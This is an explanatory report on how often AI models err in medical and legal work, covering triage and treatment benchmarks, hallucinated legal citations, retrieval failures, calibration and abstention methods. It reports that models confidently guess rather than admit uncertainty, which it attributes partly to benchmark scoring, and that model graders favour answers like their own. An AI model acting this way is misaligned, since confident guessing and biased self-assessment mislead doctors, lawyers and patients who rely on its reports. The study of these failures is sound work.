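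They then listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take across the 100 cases, such as ordering a particular test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. The model should recommend any action rated 7 or more, so leaving one out counts as an error of omission. Recommending an action rated 3 or less counts as an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

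In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested giving the next infusion more slowly, with drugs to reduce the reaction.

The main results cover 20 general models and four clinical tools that answer from medical literature, which the researchers tested in May and June 2026. Following a system's recommendations could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

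Wu and colleagues say that their marking of omissions was very strict, and often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions were of advice to the patient or plans for follow-up, which a doctor asking a narrow question may not have expected. Asking for a complete plan improved the general models' scores, so some omissions came from short answers rather than a lack of knowledge. On the other hand, the list of actions could be incomplete. Eight language models proposed the original options and physicians then reviewed them, so an action that all eight models left out may never have counted as an omission.

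The benchmark also has far too few independent tasks to find rare failures. Physicians chose ten changes to each case that should not affect the right advice, which gives 1,100 tasks in all. Every model did worse on the altered versions. But results for versions of the same case are strongly correlated, at between 0.5 and 0.85. Under the standard correction for clusters of similar questions, the 1,100 tasks are about as informative as 120 to 180 independent ones. That is enough to distinguish a model that makes severe errors in 3% of cases from one that makes them in 25%.

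Contamination is less of a worry than with exams because the researchers have published only 30% of the cases. To see how access to the answers would affect scores, they gave one model the published cases with the experts' recommendations and trained another on them. Both became nearly perfect on the published cases but not on the unpublished ones. None of the systems they evaluated showed that pattern.

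Other tests also find that models err more by omission than by giving dangerous advice. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models separately for harm by omission and by commission. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for commission, and Claude Opus averaged 0.79 and 0.16. Llama 4 Maverick was worse on both, at 2.28 and 0.60. A model that avoids risky advice can therefore look very safe to a tester who counts only harmful statements. Earlier work by Draelos and colleagues, which *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) summarises, found unsafe responses to 5–13% of 222 patient questions, but it tested GPT-4o and other models that developers have since replaced.

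Researchers disagree about whether hospitals should prefer products made for medicine. In the NOHARM results, the clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error. But Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, found that general-purpose models did better on medical benchmarks. According to eMarketer, they compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two popular clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI.

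The choice of test may explain much of the disagreement. Vishwanath and colleagues' comparison relied partly on HealthBench, and the general models may have seen exam questions in training. The instructions also matter. When Wu and colleagues asked for complete plans, the general models improved but the clinical tools got worse, perhaps because the tools' makers had already tuned them with their own instructions. The NOHARM cases are closer to what doctors ask such tools, so they are probably the better guide, at least for questions a primary care doctor would send to a specialist. They provide little evidence about emergencies or hospital wards. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, adds that there is little independent evidence on whether either kind of product improves patients' health.

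### Triage by chatbots

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice on how soon to seek care given by ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 short cases, and the researchers presented each in 16 versions, for 960 responses in total. Each time, the product had to recommend monitoring at home, seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that, compared with the judgment of three physicians, ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of 52% of emergencies and overrated the urgency of 65% of non-urgent cases.

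Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, found from the released data that the figure for emergencies rests on only four of the 60 cases. These were the only cases for which the emergency department was the sole acceptable answer. Two concern asthma attacks and two diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Of the 64 responses to these four cases, 33 were not urgent enough, and 28 of those 33 were about asthma.

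Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the 60 cases through six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all older than the models of late 2026. With the original instructions, about 82% of the answers fell within the acceptable range. The researchers also rewrote the cases as a patient might describe them, and let the models answer freely instead of choosing a letter. The table shows how often the models' answers to the four emergency cases were not urgent enough.

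| | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's wording | 21% | 50% |

The 50% is less alarming than it looks, because every one of those answers told the patient to see someone the same day. Most also said when to go straight to the emergency department, for example if a blood test result was bad. The scale had no category for "today", so the markers put such answers under "24 to 48 hours". In an earlier experiment, format had the opposite effect. On a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in only 4 of 25 when it had to pick a letter.

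These results don't show that the models are reliable. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and because each format produced new answers, they can't fully separate worse advice from worse scoring. All six models also struggled with the asthma case that gave only symptoms, though a clinician on the team doubted that going to the emergency department was the only defensible advice, since the patient could still speak in full sentences. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. The 17% is also a poor estimate, because four cases about two illnesses are too few to measure that rate.

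A better test would let the patient reply. About 60% of the free-text answers depended on something the patient was supposed to check or report, and 37% included at least one direct question. Nurses and doctors triage this way too, but a single-message test ends before the patient can answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for tests with scripted replies. OpenAI already simulates long conversations about mental health and self-harm, although it grades them against its own safety policies. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji says the decisive evidence will come from real triage, where members of the public have to describe their own symptoms.

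### Who marks the answers, and against what?

Doctors cannot mark every answer from every new model, so most tests of free-text answers use another model to mark them. Okonkwo and colleagues object that such an evaluation is only as trustworthy as its marker, and they used fixed answer keys instead. Answer keys work well for multiple choice. For short written answers, the researchers used a program that looks for the expected words, so it can mark a correct answer wrong if it is worded differently. An answer key for a full treatment plan would be even harder to write.

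Models used as markers can agree with doctors fairly well. Wu and colleagues compared their model marker with three physicians on 1,410 judgments. They measured agreement using kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.80 between the marker and the physicians, and 0.78 among the physicians themselves. OpenAI reports a similar result for HealthBench.

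A model used as a marker can have good average agreement and still favour some answers. Kim and colleagues found that models tend to accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. When OpenAI reported that its models had beaten doctors on HealthBench, a test it wrote, its own GPT-4.1 marked the replies. The main *IatroBench* scores come from Claude Opus, which was one of the six models tested and had the lowest score for omission harm. This doesn't show that either set of results is wrong, and testers can check for favouritism by repeating the marking with other models. Wu and colleagues did this with Claude and Gemini, and OpenAI's models still scored highest. *No-Harm-Jury* proposes using a panel of several models as markers, which should help as long as they don't make the same mistakes.

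Some apparent errors by the models or their markers are disagreements about medicine. A clinician reviewed 15 contested triage answers, and in every case at least one of the two models marking them had interpreted the advice as the clinician did. But the clinician's own judgement of how urgently the patient should be seen fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only 6 of the 15 cases. If doctors differ that much, a model can lose marks for advice that many of them would give.

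How good a score looks also depends on what the model is compared with. OpenAI's clinician product scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional, which is mediocre against the 100 an ideal answer would earn but good against the doctors' 43.7. In the NOHARM study, many of the models also outscored general physicians working without AI. The fairest comparison is with whatever help the patient would otherwise get. For someone who would wait months to see a specialist, even the worst model in that study carried less potential for severe harm than doing nothing. If the patient's doctor can phone a specialist that afternoon, the fair comparison is with the specialist. By the specialists' standard, even the best system's advice could have led to severe harm in about one case in 34.

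## How reliable are the models on legal tasks?

A statement of law should rest on authority, meaning a statute, regulation or earlier court decision that the reader can look up. Much medical advice rests on a doctor's judgment, so legal answers should in principle be easier to check. But a legal answer can fail in several ways, and most of them take some reading to find.

Suppose a lawyer asks a research assistant whether a tenant can stop paying rent while the heating is broken. The assistant answers yes, because the state's highest court held in *Harlow v. Pike* that a tenant "may withhold all rent until the landlord restores the heat". (Both the case and the quotation are fictional.) The lawyer has to check five things:

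1. The case exists. The model may have made it up.
2. The quotation is accurate. Perhaps the judge wrote "part of the rent".
3. The case supports the answer. The judge may have been summarising the tenant's argument before rejecting it.
4. The case is still good law. The same court may have overruled it ten years later.
5. The case binds the court that will hear the dispute. If *Harlow* comes from the neighbouring state, the local judge need not follow it.

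A lawyer can detect a made-up case in seconds by searching a database, but to find other errors, they have to read the judgment around the quotation and check how later courts treated the case.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model could answer yes and cite a real rule that sets a 30-day deadline, but the next part of the same rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A test that checked only whether the citation was real and on topic would pass this answer. This mistake would only make the user hurry, but telling someone who lost to a private company that they have 60 days could make them miss their chance to appeal.

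### Answering from memory

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of this problem, though it is now mostly of historical interest. It sampled 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of US federal courts and put more than 800,000 questions about them to four models that could not look anything up. The questions ranged from whether a case was real to what it had decided. On questions with a known answer, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. When asked whether two Supreme Court decisions agreed, the models did little better than chance. They were good at confirming that real cases existed, but partly because they tended to answer yes about any case.

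Most of these cases were obscure, and the models did better on prominent ones. Developers have also replaced all four models. But people still ask chatbots to draft legal documents from memory, and this is still not safe with newer models. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight successive ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated only if the case did not exist or had a different name from the one cited. The hallucination rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

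If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations from GPT-5.1 has about a 74% chance of containing at least one fake citation, compared with 22% for that version of GPT-4o. Newer models also cite more cases per document, so there is more to check. Some fake citations reach judges. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026.

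### How retrieval works

Legal research products try to avoid this problem with retrieval-augmented generation. The maker splits its library of judgments and statutes into short passages. A separate model, called an embedder, turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a lawyer asks a question, the embedder turns it into numbers too, and the software fetches the passages whose numbers are closest. The language model then receives the question and these passages and writes an answer that cites them.

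The model can now use the text of the case instead of relying on what it learned in training, and the lawyer can click through to the source. Some companies concluded that they had solved the problem of hallucination. LexisNexis, one of the two companies that dominate US legal research, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content.

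Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims in spring 2024. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly beforehand, so they could not later pick those that made the products look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 were about differences between courts or recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false assumption.

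The researchers counted both false statements and citations that did not support the claim as hallucinations. For example, an answer that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage would be correct, but it would count as a hallucination if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Accurate answers had to be correct and properly supported. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

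| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | over 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 1 in 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | over 1 in 6 |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without looking anything up. But Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, looks safer in the table than it was, because it so often gave no usable answer. Nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. Westlaw's answers had more chances to include something false because they were longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI.

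The companies disputed the results, partly over which product the researchers had tested. The first version of the study covered Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, which draws only on articles by the company's own lawyers, and not its main Westlaw tool, which searches cases and statutes. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool but granted it after the first results came out. The Westlaw tool then hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters said its internal testing had found a lower rate.

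The questions were deliberately hard, so these figures are not estimates of how often the products failed in everyday use. They also predate LexisNexis's Protégé assistant, released in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters's new CoCounsel, released that August. The results do show that retrieval did not eliminate hallucinations, although the advertising had claimed it did.

### How retrieval fails

AI legal research tools sometimes retrieve the wrong documents. When Magesh and colleagues asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated concept. Another question involved an airline seeking to dismiss a claim over a fatal plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the legal issue was negligence. A search for similar text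 can skip the step of identifying the legal issue, which a good lawyer does before searching.

The model can also misread the right document. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land and cited a case about it, without mentioning that the court in that case had struck the law down. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' rights over things they made in the online game Second Life, when the judgment only described an announcement by the game's owner.

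Overruled cases are a particular danger. Lexis+ AI presented the rule from one California case as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. Searching for similar text makes this error more likely, because a judgment that overrules an earlier case usually discusses it at length. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without a citation, which made these unreliable statements harder to check than those with citations. The researchers suspect that the software removed citations to cases flagged as bad law but left the statements that depended on them.

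A user's question may also contain a false assumption. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI described a real case by a different judge. But the products handled false assumptions better than the researchers expected. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool often corrected them, and accepting them contributed to at most 6% of any product's hallucinations.

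The main cause of hallucinations differed by product. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of those from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw's tool, where reasoning errors contributed to 61%. Better retrieval would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more.

Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, separated the two causes experimentally. They wrote 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and tested every pairing of three embedders and two language models. The share of correct answers was 93–95% with an embedder made by their own company, Isaacus, and 73–77% with embedders from Google and OpenAI. Changing the language model from GPT-5.2 to Gemini 3.1 Pro improved correctness by 1.6 points on average. Worse retrieval also led to more fabricated material in answers, perhaps because the models had less useful material to work from.

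Isaacus sells the winning embedder, and the Butlers deliberately worded the questions differently from the passages that answered them, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use. GPT-5.2 also marked the answers, including its own, although the Butlers' check found its marking 99% accurate. The library was a single manual for Victoria, with no neighbouring state's law that could be confused with it, so 95% is probably too optimistic for a tool that searches every US court.

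### How far have the error rates fallen?

The most useful comparison with lawyers comes from *VLAIR*, a study that the testing company Vals AI ran in July 2025. Six large US law firms helped write 200 research questions like those they meet in practice. The questions went to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT, and lawyers who could use any tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who had written them.

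The AI products scored 74–78% overall and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal products averaged 80%, the same as ChatGPT, but they scored six points higher than ChatGPT for citing suitable sources, which matters to a lawyer who has to check the answer. Nearly every participant did worse on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, where scores averaged 14 points lower.

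The lawyers' result is better than it looks. They got fewer zeros than the AI products, and lost marks partly because their short answers left out points that the marking guide expected. But the AI products beat them on three quarters of the questions, often by a wide margin. Vals AI sent each question without any follow-up, which is not how most people do research. It also told the products which jurisdiction's law to search, which removed one of the easiest ways to go wrong.

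The best product in 2024 answered 65% of Magesh and colleagues' questions accurately, and those in the 2025 study averaged about 80% accuracy. Legal products have probably improved, but we can't tell by how much from these figures because the products, questions and marking all changed. The market leaders' newer products still make mistakes. LLRX describes an April 2026 US appeals court decision, *U.S. v. Farris*, about a brief prepared with CoCounsel that cited real cases but included some false quotations.

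Models score much lower on harder tests. On Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), in which AI agents research questions across many areas of US law, the leading model on November 5 was Gemini 4 Carbon, with an "all-pass" score of 55.77%. An answer can fail for leaving out a single required point, so a failed answer would not necessarily mislead a client. Scores can also be low because of how a test's problems were chosen. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, built one test from case-law problems that leading models could not solve (Toulme, 2026, *Introducing BigLaw Bench*), so low scores on it are almost guaranteed at first.

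The questions and answer keys can also be wrong. Butler and Butler criticise a question in Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known general benchmark, about which of two brothers owns which plot of land. The question omits the land's location, although property law varies from place to place, and the official answer gives both plots to one brother even though his estate had corrected the records to give him only one. Vals AI had to discard one of its own questions because it named the wrong jurisdiction, an error that three of the four AI products and the lawyers had noticed.

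### Drafting and contract review

Lawyers also use AI to draft documents and read contracts. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* tests agents on 120 such tasks in 24 areas of practice. In a typical task from Harvey's public set, the agent reads the contracts of a company that is up for sale and reports each contract's terms on a change of ownership. The agent's work passes only if it meets every item on a checklist and contains no hallucination that would mislead a reader on a point of substance.

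In early December 2026, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 led with a pass rate of 20.8%, although it met 94.4% of the individual criteria. The pass rate is much lower because an agent must meet every criterion to pass a task. If a task had 27 independent criteria and an agent met each one 94.4% of the time, it would meet all 27 only 21% of the time. The typical result is a nearly complete draft with something missing, much like the medical answers that leave out a test or a follow-up appointment. A partner would often find similar gaps in a junior lawyer's first draft, but would have to know the contracts well enough to notice them.

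Hallucination rates varied far more between models than the share of criteria met. Astra for Law made about three material hallucinations per 100 tasks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 made 168, although it met slightly more of the criteria (96.0%). A firm that chose a model by the criteria alone could therefore pick one that hallucinates more than once per task on average. Even the low rate covers only claims that testers could check against the documents supplied, and working from supplied documents is easier for a model than finding the right law.

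In Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results*, from earlier in 2026, the best model passed 7.1% of tasks. The top score has since risen to 20.8%. The tasks and scoring have changed too, but the new scoring is stricter about hallucinations, so the rise probably reflects some real progress.

Another model can help check a draft's citations. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and added examples of models misdescribing cases. GPT-5, with search tools, found 84.4% of the errors. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations, 83.2% of misstated rulings and only 52.8% of wrong page references. Judging from its combined score, about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. About a quarter of the citations in the test were bad, far more than in most briefs, so false alarms would normally make up an even larger share of its warnings.

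### Why outsiders struggle to test the products

Legal research products are much harder to test than general models, which anyone can buy access to and query automatically thousands of times. LexisNexis's terms prohibit automated queries, so Magesh and colleagues pasted in each question by hand, then had people with legal training read every answer and its sources. They therefore asked only 202 questions, while the earlier study of general models used hundreds of thousands. With so few questions, a measured hallucination rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 22%.

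They also could not see exactly which passages the software had passed to the model, which made it hard to tell a retrieval failure from a reading failure. The products changed during testing, and LexisNexis released a new version soon afterwards.

Vals AI avoids some of these obstacles by testing products with their makers' permission, but it lets companies withdraw before publication. LexisNexis withdrew from the parts of the first study that were published in February 2025, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part in the later study of legal research, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. If companies that expect a poor score stay away, the published results will make legal products look better than they are. At least one of the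 companies Vals AI tested is also its customer.

Thomson Reuters now has its own benchmark. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes experienced attorneys reviewing CoCounsel's work on 50 complex tasks. This is better than no testing, but Alexander is the company's vice president for CoCounsel's reliability, and a company that designs its own benchmark can choose which tasks to include. The maker of a tool that detects bleeding in the brain also runs its own tests, but it has to satisfy the FDA before selling the tool.

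A large law firm can run a private trial of an AI product. Magesh and colleagues mention that Paul Weiss, which has annual revenue of over $2 billion, did this with Harvey but published no figures. A two-person practice considering Harvey can't learn anything from that trial and is unlikely to have time to run its own.

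## Can a model signal when it is likely to be wrong?

A small law firm that can't test an AI research assistant could still use it fairly safely if the assistant flagged the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose it answers 200 questions and gets ten wrong. If it flags 20 answers that include all ten errors, the firm has to check only those 20. But if the flags catch only four of the errors, the other six look safer than they would have without flags.

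### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the example of a weather forecaster in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. The table shows the same check for an imaginary model that answers 1,000 questions.

| Stated confidence | Questions | Correct | Accuracy |
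|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 376 | 94% |
| 80% | 300 | 225 | 75% |
| 60% | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 40% | 100 | 30 | 30% |

This model is well calibrated in the top row and overconfident in the others. When it gives a lawyer an answer with 60% confidence, that answer has only about a 50% chance of being correct.

To be useful, the model's confidence has to be well calibrated and also higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The model gets 731 of the 1,000 questions right, so if it had stated 73% confidence every time, it would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't have helped anyone decide which answers to check.

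### What abstention costs

A product maker can set a confidence threshold below which the model abstains, meaning that it declines to answer or refers the question to a person. For the imaginary model, two possible thresholds give these results:

| | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Share of answers wrong | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstains | 1,000 | 269 | 27% | 0 |
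| Abstains below 70% | 700 | 99 | 14% | 130 |
| Abstains below 90% | 400 | 24 | 6% | 355 |

The 70% threshold looks worthwhile because it prevents 170 errors and loses 130 correct answers. Raising it to 90% prevents another 75 errors but loses 225 more correct answers, or three for every error prevented. The increase is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

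Kalai and colleagues give a general rule. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a probability *p* of being right can then expect to earn

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

by answering, which is more than zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. If an error costs 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If an error costs 9 points, it should be more than 90% likely. (The paper prints the penalty for 75% as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

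The right threshold therefore depends on the question. A doctor who asks for possible causes of a rash may welcome a suggestion that is probably wrong, but an answer about a child's dose of morphine needs to be far more certain. Even the strict threshold leaves 24 errors in which the model stated 95% confidence, and people are least likely to look for those errors.

### Asking the model how sure it is

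The simplest method is to have the model give a percentage chance that each answer is right. The product maker then tests it on several hundred questions with known answers, makes a table like the first one above, and corrects the percentages. If answers marked 80% are right 75% of the time, the product can display 75% instead. This correction doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones in the same row, so it's useless if the model marks nearly everything 95%.

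A model's confidence gives some useful indication of whether it is likely to be wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions. But later training can make calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards the model for preferred answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models systematically overestimate how likely they are to be right.

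Multiple-choice questions also make confidence easier to measure, because the tester can read off the probability the model gives each answer letter. When a model writes freely, it can divide the probability among dozens of wordings of the same claim, so a low probability for one sentence may mean only that there were other good ways to write it.

### Asking the same question ten times

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) avoids the wording problem by measuring whether repeated answers agree in meaning. For example, if a tenant asks several times how long they have to appeal against an eviction order, the method checks whether the answers give the same deadline, even if they word it differently.

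1. The software puts the question to the model ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
2. Another model compares the answers and groups those that imply each other. "You have ten days" and "the deadline is the tenth day after the order" go together.
3. The software works out the share of answers in each group, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and calculates the entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

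If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If four give ten days, three give fourteen, two give seven and one gives thirty, it is 1.85. Ten different answers would give the maximum of 3.32. The product abstains when the entropy is above a limit its maker chose.

Semantic entropy works because a model that lacks a fact tends to make up a different answer each time. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, semantic entropy was consistently better at detecting errors than measures based on the probability of each word. It needs no retraining and works with different models, but it multiplies the computation needed for every answer.

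Farquhar and colleagues intended semantic entropy to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. A model that learned an overruled case as good law may cite it in all ten answers, giving an entropy of 0. A research assistant that retrieves the wrong case may also give ten matching answers based on it. Comparing ten drafts of a visit note could reveal a missing penicillin allergy if six of them mention it, but not if all ten leave it out.

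### A guarantee, with a condition

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right answer. For example, a hospital with a tool that estimates the probability of each cause of chest pain on a fixed list could use the method to produce sets that contain the true cause at least 90% of the time.

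1. The hospital collects 99 past cases in which it knows the true cause.
2. It runs the tool on each case and subtracts the probability given to the true cause from 1. If the tool gave the true cause 70%, the case scores 0.3, so high scores mark the worst misses.
3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. Suppose this is 0.85.
4. For each new patient, the tool reports every cause that would score 0.85 or less, which means every cause with a probability of at least 15%.

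If the tool gives a new patient 70% for acid reflux, 20% for angina and 10% for a strained muscle, it reports reflux and angina. A longer list signals more doubt, so the hospital could send any case with more than two listed causes to a specialist.

The guarantee assumes that any of the 100 patients, the 99 earlier ones and the new one, was equally likely to be the new one. The new patient's score is then equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th-lowest earlier score. This is true even if the tool's probabilities are badly wrong, although a bad tool will need longer lists.

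If the new patients don't resemble the calibration cases, the guarantee fails. A hospital that calibrates the tool on adults can't rely on the 90% guarantee in its children's ward. In law, last year's questions may no longer resemble this year's after a new statute. The product maker also has to recalibrate whenever the model changes.

The 90% is also an average over all patients. If 100 of 1,000 patients are children, the sets could include the true cause for 840 of the 900 adults but only 60 of the 100 children, and still meet the target. The hospital can fix this by calibrating the tool separately for children, which requires more cases with known answers. Open-ended work is a harder problem because it has no fixed list of answers. To use the method on visit notes, a product maker would have to apply it to a narrower question, such as whether to keep each statement in the draft.

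### Why models guess

All three methods would be less necessary if models answered "I don't know" when they were likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that developers have been training them to guess instead. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses on 1,000 questions, with a 10% chance of being right each time, will score about 100 points more than one that abstains. Developers compete on these tests, so they tend to produce models that guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit.

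People's preferences add to the problem. Developers train models on human ratings of the models' answers, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hesitant one.

Some errors arise even earlier, in pretraining. A model can learn grammar and spelling from patterns in millions of examples, but it can't infer a birthday it hasn't seen often enough, because birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining. Most court decisions are obscure too, which may be why models have done better on prominent cases.

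*The System Hallucination Scale* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucinations on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system that never hallucinates is easy to build. It could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator, and otherwise say "I don't know". Such a system wouldn't be much use to a doctor, however. For medicine and law, the practical question is how much usefulness a product has to give up to avoid errors.

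Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions, as some school exams do. They again argue against scoring only accuracy in a 2026 version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Artificial Analysis (2026) has made a small change of this kind. Its Intelligence Index, which it uses to rank models, now gives 5% of its weight to avoiding hallucinations and 10% to accuracy on the same test.

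### How often the leading models guess

That test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), originally had 6,000 short factual questions in six fields, including health and law. Models answer without search or other tools. They are instructed to make clear when they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer.

The test's hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, when it doesn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in late October. Astra and Opus ran at maximum reasoning effort and Argon at high effort.

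The guessing rate is easy to misread because it doesn't reflect how much each model knows. The main measure in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a net score, the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. From these figures, we can estimate what each model would do with 1,000 questions.

| Model (effort) | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
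| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 790 | 120 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 650 | 175 | 175 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 580 | 45 | 375 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 480 | 20 | 500 |

Fable 5.2 has the best net score even though it guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer. It gives 310 more right answers than Argon and 100 more wrong ones. By the earlier arithmetic, Argon is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

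The questions don't resemble clinical or legal casework. One example in the grading instructions asks which county contained the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, an Arkansas case from 1963. A lawyer would look that up, and products that retrieve documents can too. OpenAI's Astra for Law, for example, rarely hallucinated when it worked from supplied documents. The 59% therefore doesn't measure the error rate a hospital or law firm would see in its own work. The test is more relevant to people who ask a chatbot about health or law with search turned off.

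The rate also changes between versions of a model. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92% to 51% when GPT-6 Astra arrived in September. On the current version, the rate rose from 50% for that model to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November.

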